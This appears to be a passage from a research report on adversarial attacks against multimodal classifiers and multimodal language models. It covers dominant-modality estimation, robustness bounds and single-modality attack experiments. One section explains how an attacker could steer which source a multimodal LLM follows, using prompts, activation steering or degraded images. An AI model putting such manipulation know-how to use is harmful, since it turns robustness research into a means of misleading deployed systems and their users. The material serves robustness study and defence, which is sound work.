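Colored-and-gray-MNIST is the hard case for predicting the dominant modality from single-modality accuracy. A digit's colour is strongly correlated with its label in the training set but only weakly in the evaluation data. A network given only the grey digits scores 99%, and one given only the coloured digits scores 41%. The joint network, which receives both, scores 45%. According to the greedy learner hypothesis, it learned colour first because colour is easier than shape, and once colour fitted the training set there was little left to learn from the grey image. Wu and colleagues' balancing algorithm raised the joint network's score to 91%.

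An attacker who compared the two single-modality scores would wrongly conclude that the grey image was dominant. This error depends on which data the attacker uses. On images with the training set's colours, a colour-only network should do far better than 41%, and the comparison would point less clearly to grey. But public scores normally come from held-out test data, where a shortcut like this may no longer work.

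The example also shows a weakness of measuring reliance by lost accuracy. If colour is misleading on the test data, removing it can leave accuracy unchanged or raise it, even though many answers depended on colour. Gat and colleagues allow for negative perceptual scores for this reason. An attacker wants to know how often changing a modality changes the answer, whether or not the original answer was right. Counting changed answers would measure this without labels.

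### Dominance from one input to the next

The dominant modality can differ between inputs, even within the same network. *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measures it for each clip with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a reward among players. The network is run on every combination of modalities, with the missing ones set to zero. A correct answer earns one point for each modality present, and a wrong answer earns none. Each modality's contribution is the average number of points it adds over all the orders in which the modalities can be added. If an audio-visual network is right with both modalities and with sound alone, but wrong with the picture alone, the sound contributes (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and the picture (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

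On average, one modality contributed far more than the other on Kinetics Sounds, a dataset of short video clips with sound, and on UCF-101, where the inputs are video frames and optical flow (estimated motion between frames). Individual clips could differ from the average even within a class. For example, the picture counted for more relative to sound in a motorcycling clip where the wheel was clearly visible than in one where the motorcycle was hard to see. Wei, Feng and colleagues also assembled a dataset of ten classes in which neither modality has a clear overall advantage. A network trained on it may have no meaningful dominant modality overall, even though most individual clips could have one.

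Image quality can also change the balance. Gat and colleagues tested a network that counts the people in a crowd from an image and a sound recording of the scene. With high-quality images, the perceptual score was 83% for the image and 9% for the sound, using the normalisation for comparing tasks. With low-quality images, the scores were 66% and 24%, so the image remained dominant but the network relied more on the sound. In camera-LiDAR detectors, the balance similarly varies with the object and its position.

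### Conflicts between image and text

Researchers can rarely retrain a multimodal language model many times, so they often test which modality it prefers by giving it an image and a text that disagree. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced the MC² benchmark, which was revised in 2026 and contains 2,000 such conflicts across eight tasks. Each conflict pairs a photograph with a passage that describes a similar scene but supports a different answer to the same question. The model chooses between the two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time, and the benchmark discards the response if the model changes its choice. The Vision Ratio is the share of the remaining responses that follow the image.

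Of the 20 models tested, most favoured text. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, had a Vision Ratio of only 13.4%. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 favoured the image, and within each model family the larger models followed the image more. The open models all connected an image encoder to a language model, so this basic design is not enough to predict a model's preference. Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to training data and model size. When they fine-tuned three models to go against the models' original preferences, those preferences shifted more as the share of conflicting examples in the training data increased.

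The Vision Ratio differs from reliance as this report defines it. Every model answered more than 95% of the questions correctly when given only the image or only the text. Deleting one of two matching sources would therefore barely lower a model's accuracy, so its measured reliance on either would be very low. Its preference for one source appears only when the two disagree, as they do when an attacker alters one.

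Prompts and changes to a model's internal state can both alter this preference. Zhang, Ma and colleagues asked each model to answer from the image and then from the text, and averaged the difference between its internal states over many questions. They then scaled this difference and added it to one layer while the model generated its answer, which steered the model towards either source. Steering raised the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers that followed the text from 35.4% to 63.6%, while an instruction in the prompt raised it only to 37.7%. Instructions worked much better on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, where they raised the share that followed the image from 37.5% to 52.8%, compared with 57.1% for steering. An attacker who can add text to the prompt may therefore be able to change which modality the model follows without access to its internals.

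The preference measured on a benchmark also depends on how hard its images and texts are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, built image-text conflicts in which they could adjust the difficulty of each source separately. They measured a model's uncertainty about each source by the entropy of its answer when it saw that source alone, which is low when one answer gets nearly all the probability. With H_t for text and H_v for the image, the relative uncertainty is

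ΔH = 2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v).

In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. The models differed in their balance point, the value of ΔH at which a model was equally likely to follow either source. A model with a negative balance point favours images, because it follows the text only when the text is clearly easier. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL on this dataset because more of these images were easy for it, but Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger underlying preference for images. The same falling curve appeared on tasks from MC². Dominance in these models therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the input.

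An attacker can influence the part that depends on the input. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, blurred the images given to a Qwen3 model. A moderate blur reduced its accuracy on images alone from 85.4% to 77.4%. When a conflicting text was also present, the same blur cut the share of answers that followed the image from 47.3% to 14.1% and raised the share that followed the text from 42.2% to 74.0%. An attacker who degrades the image may thus make text the dominant modality, but this helps only if the text is wrong or the attacker also controls it.

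*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) goes further and calls the preferred modality "essentially arbitrary". The researchers gave 13 models two passages that contradicted each other and the model's own knowledge, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. Reversing the order of the passages reversed the overall preference of eight models on one dataset and six on the other. InternVL3-8B strongly favoured the text when the picture came first and favoured the picture when the text came first. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the picture in every such test, and both LLaVA models always favoured the text. These results do not contradict the MC² rankings, because pictures of text differ greatly from the photographs in that benchmark, but they suggest that an attacker should not assume that a ranking for one input format holds for another.

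### What an attacker needs

With full access to the target, an attacker can compute utilization rates or look for signs of preference in the internal layers. *Tri-PvP* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the layers of two models that accept text, images and audio. Most of the classifiers could detect a bias towards a modality better than chance within the first two layers. Image bias was the easiest to detect and audio bias the hardest. An attacker who can run PGD on each modality hardly needs such classifiers, though.

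Of the 65 studies whose experiments Jain and colleagues catalogue in their survey of attacks on multimodal language models, 36 assume a black-box attacker, who has no such shortcut. If such an attacker can submit inputs and see the answers, they can still use deletion, shuffling and conflicting inputs, or compare errors. *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models* (2026) found that two models given a face and a voice made errors much like those they made with the face alone. When Gemma 3n failed on voices alone, it tended strongly to answer "neutral", but this tendency almost vanished when it was also given the face. These methods have worked in experiments, provided the system accepts altered or missing modalities and allows enough queries.

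A substitute model is less certain to reveal the target's preference. The repeated trainings by Wu and colleagues are the closest available test, because each network could serve as a substitute for the others. Under the earlier assumption of equal-sized imbalances, two independently trained networks favour the same modality with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 63% for Colored-and-gray-MNIST, 51% for ModelNet40 and 72% for NVGesture. Training many substitutes would identify the modality that networks usually favour, but this would match the target's preference only 75%, 58% and 83% of the time. The experiments measured how much preferences vary between networks, not whether a substitute can predict the preference of an unseen target.

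The easiest way to predict the dominant modality is to compare public single-modality scores, though the evidence for this method is mixed. It works when one modality is much more useful than the other in both training and testing. In Social-IQ, a network classifies answers to questions about a video as correct or incorrect. Gat and colleagues found that a classifier given only the answer scored 68.7%, slightly more than the 67.4% of a network given all the inputs. Shuffling the answers also reduced the full network's accuracy the most, by 10.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the videos and 2.2 for the questions. Hu and colleagues found similar agreement between single-modality scores and reliance in classifying the sentiment of tweets, where text alone did as well as text and images together.

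Single-modality scores barely help predict the dominant modality on ModelNet40, where the two views are almost equally accurate, and they predict the wrong one on Colored-and-gray-MNIST. They can also fail to show that a network relies on a modality at all. Gat and colleagues built an artificial task in which the label depends on whether two numbers, one from each modality, have the same sign. Neither number predicts the label alone, so both single-modality scores would be at chance, yet shuffling either number reduced a small neural network's accuracy from 100% to about 50%.

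Public scores on visual benchmarks may help an attacker estimate how readily a multimodal language model follows images compared with other models. Across ten models, Zhang, Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.964 between the Vision Ratio and average accuracy on seven visual benchmarks. These scores don't indicate whether a model prefers images to text. Zhang, Ma and colleagues warn that someone who knows the favoured modality could hide harmful content in it, but their correlation comes from unaltered photographs and openly conflicting text, not from attacks.

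## Why reliance alone does not determine the best target

An attacker who has correctly identified the dominant modality still needs the third premise, that perturbing that modality does the most damage for a given budget. The main theoretical argument for this premise comes from Yang and colleagues' 2024 work on modality preference. They introduced the vulnerability indicator η = cτ and calculated how large a perturbation must be before it can change a network's answer.

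### Margin, fusion weight and sensitivity

The argument applies to late-fusion networks like the trumpet classifier, with separate encoders and a linear final layer. Take a trumpet clip that the network classifies correctly, with "saxophone" as the closest wrong class. In the sound's block of the final layer, subtract the saxophone weights from the trumpet weights and call the result uₐ. If φₐ is the list of sound features, the sound puts "trumpet" ahead by uₐ·φₐ points. Yang and colleagues split this lead into two factors:

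- The fusion weight cₐ = ‖uₐ‖₂ measures how strongly a change in the sound features can affect the decision.
- The margin ζₐ = uₐ·φₐ / cₐ is the distance from the sound features to the boundary where the sound alone scores both classes equally. It is negative if the sound favours "saxophone".

The frame has its own cᵥ and ζᵥ. The total lead, or score gap, is

G = cₐζₐ + cᵥζᵥ + β,

where β is the difference between the two classes' constants.

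The sensitivity τₐ is the smallest number such that |ζₐ(x) − ζₐ(x′)| ≤ τₐ‖x − x′‖₂ for all sounds x and x′. A change of length 1 in the sound therefore changes its margin by at most τₐ and the score gap by at most ηₐ = cₐτₐ.

### The smallest successful perturbation

Suppose an attacker alters the sound by a length dₐ and the frame by dᵥ, just enough to make the two classes tie. The margins after the attack are ζₐ′ and ζᵥ′. The lower bound follows in four steps.

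1. A tie means that cₐζₐ′ + cᵥζᵥ′ + β = 0. Subtracting this from the expression for G removes the constant: G = cₐ(ζₐ − ζₐ′) + cᵥ(ζᵥ − ζᵥ′).
2. Neither margin can fall by more than its sensitivity times the length of the perturbation, so G ≤ ηₐdₐ + ηᵥdᵥ.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most √(ηₐ² + ηᵥ²) · √(dₐ² + dᵥ²). The second root is the length d of the whole perturbation.
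4. Dividing gives d ≥ G / √(ηₐ² + ηᵥ²).

This is Theorem 3.3 of Yang and colleagues. Their Proposition 3.4 covers single-modality attacks. If the frame stays clean, dᵥ is zero and step 2 gives dₐ ≥ G/ηₐ. It likewise gives dᵥ ≥ G/ηᵥ if the sound stays clean. The two bounds have the same numerator, so the modality with the larger indicator has the smaller bound.

Suppose the score gap is 6, the fusion weights are 2 for audio and 1 for video, and the sensitivities are 3 and 1, respectively. The indicators are then 6 and 1. An attack on audio alone must have a length of at least 1, and an attack on video alone at least 6. If the attacker can alter both, the bound is 6/√37, or about 0.99, so adding video to an audio attack barely lowers it.

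Shifting weight from audio to video, with the gap held at 6, gives the following bounds:

| Audio weight | Video weight | η for audio | η for video | Bound for audio | Bound for video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.4 |

Audio is still the weaker modality when the weights are equal, because its encoder is three times as sensitive as the video encoder. Video becomes the weaker modality only when the ratio of audio weight to video weight falls below 1 to 3, or in general when cₐ/cᵥ falls below τᵥ/τₐ.

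These numbers all apply to a single pair of classes. Suppose "cello" trails "trumpet" by 8 points, but the audio indicator for that pair is 16. An attack on the sound could then reach "cello" with a perturbation of length 0.5, even though "saxophone" initially trailed by less. A complete guarantee therefore takes the smallest bound over all the wrong classes, and the more vulnerable modality can differ between pairs.

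### Where reliance enters the bound

For a given gap, the bounds do not depend on how much each modality contributes to it. With β = 0, margins of 2.5 for audio and 1 for video give a gap of 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 1 = 6, of which audio contributes 5. Margins of 0.5 for audio and 5 for video also give a gap of 6, but video contributes 5. In both cases the bounds are 1 for audio and 6 for video. If most clips resembled the second one, the network would rely mainly on video, yet its guarantee against attacks on audio would still be weaker.

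Reliance can affect the ranking only through c and τ. Yang and colleagues expect the preferred modality to have the larger fusion weight. Its sensitivity could be high or low, because a modality becomes preferred during training based on how well it separates the classes. Their argument therefore holds only if that modality is also vulnerable, a condition missing from the advice to attack the dominant modality.

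The link between preference and fusion weight is plausible but unproved. In the gradients derived earlier, the update to a modality's block of weights is the shared error times the modality's features, so a modality that develops strong features while the error is still large should get larger weights. But a modality can also contribute strongly through large features and small weights. Doubling every feature of the sound encoder and halving its block in the final layer leaves the network's answers unchanged, while cₐ halves and τₐ doubles. Only their product describes how the network behaves, so a large c alone does not identify a vulnerable modality.

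Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, derived the same bound for networks that take a weighted average of each modality's class scores. If every modality has the same weight, sensitivity alone determines the ranking, no matter how much more accurate one modality is. They conclude that larger margins make a network more robust, but this holds only if the sensitivities stay the same. For example, multiplying a single-modality network's scores by ten multiplies both its margin and its sensitivity by ten, which leaves its robustness unchanged. Some of their networks also choose the weights separately for each input, but the proof keeps the weights fixed during the attack, so it does not cover perturbations that change them.

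Retraining can also change the sensitivities, so the threshold of 1 to 3 could shift as a defender adjusts the weights. *SAGG* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) estimated how sensitive the two encoders were after three kinds of training on Kinetics-Sounds. GMML is a balancing method that scales gradients, and SAGG skips training clips whose features have an unusual size. The last column below gives the ratio of audio weight to video weight at which the order would change if the estimates are used as values of τ.

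| Training | Audio encoder | Video encoder | Ratio at which the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 8.74 | 6.31 | 0.72 |
| GMML | 6.52 | 5.18 | 0.79 |
| SAGG | 4.83 | 4.26 | 0.88 |

Both methods made both encoders less sensitive and narrowed the gap between their sensitivities. With equal fusion weights, audio would still have the larger indicator in every row. The true ratios could differ because these estimates measure changes in an encoder's whole feature vector, while τ measures only changes along the direction that separates two classes.

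### From a guarantee to an attack

The bounds are useful mainly to a defender. In the worked example, no sound perturbation shorter than 1 and no frame perturbation shorter than 6 can change the answer. It doesn't follow that a sound perturbation of length 1 will succeed, or even that the sound is easier to attack.

The sensitivity is a maximum over all inputs, and an encoder may be steepest far from the clip being attacked. Suppose the sound encoder reaches its sensitivity of 3 only on nearly silent recordings, and near the trumpet clip its margin changes by at most 0.4 per unit. An attack on the sound then needs a perturbation of length at least 6/(2 × 0.4) = 7.5. If the frame encoder keeps its full slope of 1 along the attacker's path, an attack on the frame succeeds at length 6. Ranking the two inputs by true distance then gives the opposite order from ranking them by η.

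*The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) makes the same point about Lipschitz constants in general. A large upper bound on the constant doesn't show that a network is vulnerable, although a small one guarantees robustness. The local Lipschitz constant, which covers only inputs near a given one, is a better indicator of how a network will respond to attack.

Even a steep encoder may have too little range to change the decision. Suppose "trumpet" leads "saxophone" by 6 points, 1 of which comes from the sound. If no recording could favour "saxophone" by more than 3 points, the worst possible sound still leaves "trumpet" ahead by 2, so no attack on the sound alone can succeed, however large. A modality on which the network hardly relies may have such a narrow range, so low reliance can protect against attacks on that modality in a way that η does not capture.

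A bound combined with a successful attack can show which input is easier to attack for a single clip. If PGD finds a sound perturbation of length 4 that changes the answer, the sound is easier to attack, because any successful frame perturbation must have a length of at least 6. Two lower bounds alone cannot show this unless the network's scores are linear in the raw inputs. The slopes of such a network are the same everywhere, so both bounds are exact, provided the attacker can perturb the input in any direction.

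Two valid bounds for the same network can also differ, because the size of a bound depends partly on the method of proof. Zhang and Zhang prove that a single-modality attack must have length at least G/(2L), where L is the encoder's sensitivity times the operator norm of the modality's whole weight block (the most the block can stretch any feature list). The fusion weight c is at most √2 times that norm, so their guarantee is at most 71% of G/η.

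### Estimating the sensitivities

Calculating τ exactly is impractical for most networks. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that for three-layer ReLU networks, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard. These are worst-case results and do not rule out good estimates for particular networks.

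The usual shortcuts for estimating an encoder's sensitivity can distort a comparison between modalities. Multiplying the largest possible stretch of each layer gives a valid upper bound, but the overestimate compounds with depth. If each layer's factor is double what it should be, the estimate is 32 times too high for a five-layer encoder and 1,024 times too high for a ten-layer one, so the deeper encoder could appear more vulnerable just because it has more layers. Measuring slopes at sampled inputs, as Zhang and Zhang did, avoids this inflation but can miss steeper regions elsewhere.

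Yang and colleagues call the calculation "computationally demanding" and do not explain how they estimated the sensitivities behind their maps of η for pairs of classes. Audio is the more vulnerable modality on Kinetics-Sounds in both their estimates and their attacks, but this agreement is hard to assess without knowing the estimation method.

Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 work on vulnerability-aware training, use a measure that takes less computation, with only one forward and one backward pass. They multiply the size of the loss gradient with respect to a modality's features by the size of those features. This approximates how much a small perturbation raises the loss when the perturbation's maximum size is proportional to the features' size. Because the measure describes the slope at the current input, it is more relevant to a small attack than a worst case over all inputs, but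 it gives no guarantee.

They tested the measure by using it to divide a fixed total budget among video, text and audio in CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment dataset. This helped the attacker only slightly on an ordinary network, lowering accuracy under PGD from 22.9% to 21.7%. It helped more at a larger budget on a network already trained on perturbed examples with FGSM-PCO, lowering accuracy from 61.7% to 53.6%.

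### When the modalities interact

With intermediate fusion, perturbing the frame can also alter the sound's margin. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues extend the bound by giving each margin two sensitivities, one for each input. Let τₐᵥ be the most that the sound's margin can change per unit of perturbation of the frame, and define the other three in the same way. The indicators become

- ηₐ = cₐτₐₐ + cᵥτᵥₐ for an attack on the sound;
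- ηᵥ = cₐτₐᵥ + cᵥτᵥᵥ for an attack on the frame.

The rest of the proof is unchanged. In the earlier example, audio had a weight of 2 and a sensitivity of 3, while video had a weight and sensitivity of 1. If video can also move the audio margin by up to 3 per unit, but audio has no effect on the video margin, the audio indicator is still 6 and the video indicator rises to 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Video then has the smaller bound, and so the weaker guarantee, even though audio has the larger fusion weight and is more sensitive to its own input. An attacker could affect the heavily weighted audio features by altering the video.

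The extension still needs a linear final layer with a separate block for each modality. In a transformer that mixes the inputs throughout, it is unclear which features belong to which modality. Yang and colleagues say that their multimodal transformer falls outside their assumptions because both inputs influence every token, and they apply only part of their training procedure to it.

A more general bound avoids this difficulty. For any network, let Lₐ be the most that the whole score gap can change per unit of perturbation of the sound. A successful attack on the sound then needs a perturbation of length at least G/Lₐ. This formula has no fusion weight, so it can't be used to infer vulnerability from reliance. For multimodal language models, Jain and colleagues attribute uneven vulnerability to encoders or fusion mechanisms that give modalities unequal weight or unequal robustness. Weight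 and robustness correspond loosely to c and τ, but the survey gives no formula for combining them.

### Comparing budgets across modalities

The indicator compares attacks of equal ℓ₂ length, and that length depends on the units of the input. If every audio sample given to the trumpet network were multiplied by ten and the first layer compensated, each sound would still have the same effect on the output. But the audio sensitivity would fall from 3 to 0.3, and the audio bound would rise from 1 to 10. Video, with a bound of 6, would then appear to be the weaker modality.

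If the attacker has separate budgets εₐ and εᵥ, the quantities to compare are ηₐεₐ and ηᵥεᵥ, the most that each attack could reduce the score gap. With the original indicators of 6 and 1, budgets of 0.5 for audio and 10 for video allow reductions of at most 3 and 10 points. The gap is 6, so the audio attack cannot succeed, but the video attack might. Budgets can therefore change the best target just as much as weights and sensitivities can.

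*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) calls image and LiDAR perturbations "not directly comparable" and limits image perturbations in pixel intensity and LiDAR perturbations in metres. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that the usual limit for images, a change too small to notice, does not apply to point clouds because people don't look at them. It instead limits perturbations to what the attacker's equipment can make the sensor record.

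An attack on LiDAR alone can involve several budgets. In *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), attacks move existing points by centimetres, remove points, or add new ones within a chosen radius. A larger budget did not always produce a stronger attack. When the radius for added points grew from 0.5 to 0.7 metres, the detector SECOND recovered part of its lost accuracy on the driving dataset KITTI, possibly because the points landed in less influential places. The theoretical bounds concern the best possible perturbation, which cannot become less damaging as the budget grows, but a particular attack may fail to find it.

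Counting altered elements removes the difference in units between modalities, but comparing them still requires an exchange rate. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) guarantees that a prediction will not change if an attacker alters at most r₁ elements of one modality, such as pixels, and r₂ of another, such as audio frames. It classifies many random samples of the input's elements and takes the most common answer, so an attack that alters few elements leaves most of the samples unchanged. If each sample keeps a share q of a modality's elements, it avoids r altered ones with probability of about (1 − q)ʳ. Keeping 1% of the pixels and 10% of the audio frames makes one altered audio frame about as harmful to the guarantee as ten altered pixels. This exchange rate comes from the defender's sampling rates rather than from the modalities themselves.

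Another option is to make each budget proportional to the modality's size, as Zhang and colleagues do with features. In the worked example, this would make the frame the more vulnerable modality if its ℓ₂ length were more than six times that of the sound. This could easily happen with raw inputs. If a typical colour value in a 224 by 224 frame is 0.5 and a typical audio sample is 0.1, the frame's ℓ₂ length is about 15 times that of one second of sound with 16,000 samples.

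Results in feature space can also fail to carry over to the inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to reduce their full vulnerability measure, which includes feature size. With FGSM-PCO as the base method, accuracy was 72.8% under a feature-space attack but 2.8% under an input-space attack. When they penalised the gradient alone, accuracy was 65.6% under the feature-space attack and 53.7% under the input-space attack. The first network had apparently adapted to one kind of perturbation budget without becoming robust in general.

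### When the dominant modality is the best target

A simple linear network shows how reliance and vulnerability are related. Suppose the network outputs a·x_A + b·x_B, where x_A and x_B are single numbers from modalities A and B, and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variances V_A and V_B. If the weights were fitted by least squares, removing A raises the mean squared error by a²V_A, while perturbing x_A by ε changes the output by |a|ε. Both effects grow with |a|, but reliance also depends on how much the modality normally varies, while vulnerability depends on how much the attacker may change it.

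Suppose the first modality, A, has a = 0.5 and V_A = 100, and the second, B, has b = 1 and V_B = 1. Removing A raises the loss by 25 and removing B raises it by 1, so A is dominant. But with equal budgets, perturbing B moves the output twice as far. If each budget is instead a tenth of the modality's standard deviation, A can change by 1 and B by 0.1. Perturbing A then moves the output by 0.5 and perturbing B moves it by 0.1, so the dominant modality is the better target. In this network, when budgets are proportional to normal variation, the dominant modality is always the one that lets an attacker move the output further.

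The premise also holds in the linear theory while a network is still in its single-modality phase. The weights for the modality it has not yet learned are close to zero, so perturbing that modality has almost no effect unless the perturbation budget is very large. A real network with a pretrained encoder may behave differently, because the encoder's output can change sharply with its input before the network has learned, through joint training, to use that output well.

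For the late-fusion networks that Yang and colleagues study, write D for the dominant modality and O for the other. Their argument favours attacking D if

c_D τ_D ε_D > c_O τ_O ε_O.

D's larger fusion weight satisfies the inequality only if O does not offset it with a higher sensitivity or a larger budget. Even then, the inequality compares worst cases. For D to be the better target in practice, its encoder's output must also change sharply near the inputs under attack, in a direction that favours a wrong class, and its score must be able to move far enough to change the decision. With intermediate fusion, the products must include the effect of each input on the other modality's features.

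These conditions depend on the trained network as well as the task. Yang and colleagues found audio easier to attack than video on Kinetics-Sounds. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) used different encoders on the same dataset and found video far easier to attack than audio.

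## Attacking one modality at a time in audio, video and text models

Premise 3 is that perturbing the dominant modality does the most damage for a given budget. Testing it requires two experiments on the same trained network: removing each modality in turn to find the dominant one, and attacking each in turn with comparable budgets. Yang and colleagues ran both in their 2024 work on modality preference, but most other attack studies include only the second.

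### Sound as dominant modality and best target

The main dataset, Kinetics-Sounds, has about 22,000 ten-second YouTube clips of 31 human actions that can be both seen and heard, such as playing an instrument. The network receives each clip's sound and its first, middle and last frames. Each modality has its own ResNet18, a small image network, and a linear layer classifies the joined features. After joint training, the network classifies 64.3% of clean test clips correctly. The table gives its accuracy when one modality is missing or attacked, with an ℓ₂ budget of 1.0 for each attack.

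| Modality altered | Removed | Attacked with FGM (one step) | Attacked with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 23.0% | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| Video | 48.0% | 61.6% | 61.6% |

Removing the sound lowers performance by 41.3 percentage points and removing the video lowers it by 16.3, so sound is the dominant modality. A PGD attack lowers performance by 53.3 points when it perturbs the sound, but by only 2.7 when it perturbs the video. The dominant modality is therefore the much better target, as expected from premise 3.

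Attacking the sound lowers the network's accuracy to 11.0%, while removing the sound lowers it only to 23.0%. So on at least 12% of clips, the network answers correctly from the video alone but incorrectly when the attacked sound is added. As in the trumpet example, PGD gives the network false evidence, whereas removing the sound only takes evidence away.

For video, by contrast, removal does far more harm than attack. On at least 13.6% of clips, the network needs the video to answer correctly but still answers correctly after PGD alters it. The perturbation was too small to erase the video's evidence, let alone replace it with evidence for another class.

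Reliance alone cannot explain the gap between the two attacks. The network relies on sound about 2.5 times as much as on video, yet attacking the sound lowers accuracy about 20 times as much. The rest must come from how sharply the encoders respond to changes in their inputs and how much change the budget allows. If the frames have 224 by 224 pixels, three of them contain 451,584 values, and a perturbation of length 1.0 spread evenly over them changes each value by about 0.0015. For colour values between 0 and 1, that is less than half the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Yang and colleagues do not give the size or scale of either input, so it is unclear whether the sound perturbation is also this small. Sound remained the more vulnerable modality when they varied the budget, but they always compared the two modalities at equal ℓ₂ lengths.

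They also attacked a transformer trained on VGGSound. PGD reduced its accuracy to 43.1% when applied to the video and to 22.8% when applied to the sound, so sound was again the better target. They did not report what happens when this network loses a modality.

In another experiment they measured reliance by removing each modality, not by attacking it separately. They replaced the sound encoder of the Kinetics-Sounds network with a transformer. The new network's accuracy was 55.4% on clean clips, 27.0% without sound and 33.9% without video. Sound still dominated, but the gap between accuracy without sound and without video shrank from 25 points to 7. Changing one encoder can therefore remove most of a modality's dominance even when the data stay the same.

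### Video as the best target on the same dataset

In 2022, Li and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result on Kinetics-Sounds. Their video encoder combines a transformer with a convolutional network that follows motion across frames, and the full network classifies 86.5% of clean clips correctly. Twenty steps of PGD with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.1 reduced accuracy to 6.6% when applied to the video, but only to 85.6% when applied to the sound. Attacking both reduced it to 5.0%, so an attacker who already controlled the video gained only 1.6 percentage points by also perturbing the sound.

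Li and colleagues assumed that video was dominant. They describe recognising visual events as the main task on this dataset and note that sound alone gives low accuracy, but they did not test the assumption by removing either modality from the trained network. If they are right, the two networks have different dominant modalities, and their result also supports premise 3, because in each study the dominant modality was the better target. An attacker who knew only that a target was trained on Kinetics-Sounds would then be unable to tell which input to perturb.

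Their results on AudioSet, a collection of about two million clips labelled with 527 types of sound event, are less clear-cut. They scored the network by mean average precision, which is 1 when the network ranks every correct label above every wrong one. The score fell from 0.427 on clean clips to 0.310 with attacked sound and 0.339 with attacked video. They again inferred the dominant modality from the task, expecting sound to dominate in a task about sounds, and attacking sound did lower the score more, but only slightly. They also label the clean network "G-blend" in their results table, which suggests they trained it with Gradient Blending, so the results may not show what plain joint training produces.

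*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a third study of Kinetics-Sounds, did partly measure reliance. It masked up to 30% of each clip's duration in one modality or both, using a network built from two older image networks, VGG for the frames and AlexNet for the sound. Masking the video reduced accuracy by 12.3 points more than masking the same share of the sound, so this network relied mainly on video. Part of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues may come from the data, because the three studies used versions of Kinetics-Sounds with 31, 34 and 27 classes.

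Zhang, Liang and colleagues perturbed both modalities together, so they did not test whether video was the better target. However, their results suggest that an attacker who can alter both inputs may not need to choose. They trained eight networks with different encoders and fusion methods. FGSM perturbations made on one network fooled the other seven 31.7% of the time on average. When they used seven networks to design the perturbation, their strongest attacks fooled the eighth every time. One of these attacks pushes the audio and video features apart, which exploits the match between the modalities rather than the network's greater reliance on one.

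### Text as the dominant modality

The imbalance was much larger on Food101, a set of food pictures with accompanying text. Yang and colleagues trained a network with a vision transformer for the images and the language model BERT for the text. Its accuracy was 82.2% on clean data, 78.3% without the image and 5.0% without the text, so text was overwhelmingly dominant. Kwon and colleagues had found images dominant on the same dataset with other encoders, which is another sign that dominance is a property of the trained network and not of the data.

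PGD on the image lowered accuracy by 9.4 points to 72.8%, more than twice the 3.9 points lost by removing the image. Perturbing a modality can therefore cause many errors even when the network relies on it little. But this experiment cannot test premise 3, because Yang and colleagues did not attack the text. Words are discrete, so an ℓ₂ budget has no direct equivalent for a sentence.

Yang, Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing words. One task in their study of attacks on single modalities, first published in 2021, was to classify short segments of film reviews in the CMU-MOSI dataset as positive or negative. The network used text, video and sound, and classified 79.8% of clean segments correctly. For each modality, they also trained a separate network on the other two.

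| Modality | Accuracy of a network trained without it | Accuracy of the full network when attacked | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 69.8% | 39.5% | one replaced word per sentence |
| Video | 73.4% | 51.2% | 8/256 per value |
| Sound | 78.6% | 56.9% | 0.8 per value |

The modality whose absence from training lowers accuracy most is also the best target, and the other two follow in the same order. This agrees with premise 3, but it is weaker evidence than removing a modality from the trained network. A network trained without text learns to rely on video and sound, so its accuracy shows how replaceable text is rather than how much the full network depended on it. The attack budgets are also hard to compare, because replacing one word may be a much larger change than altering each pixel value by up to 8/256, especially since the attack chose words by their influence on the prediction.

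Sound is the least useful of the three modalities, and training without it lowers performance by only 1.2 points. But attacking the sound in the full network lowers performance by 22.9 points, so an attacker who cannot alter the text can still do serious damage.

### When every modality is a sufficient target

Yang, Lin and colleagues also attacked a network trained on EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view. The network uses the frames, optical flow and sound to label each action with a verb and a noun. On clean clips, it got 59.0% of verbs and 42.1% of nouns right. After PGD on any one of the three modalities, it got no more than 0.2% of either right.

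With budgets this large, an attacker has no reason to look for the dominant modality, and there may not be a single one. Training a network without optical flow reduced verb accuracy by 9.0 points, compared with 3.2 for training without the frames. Leaving out the frames reduced noun accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 4.9 for leaving out the flow. One would expect this if motion helps to identify the action and appearance helps to identify the object.

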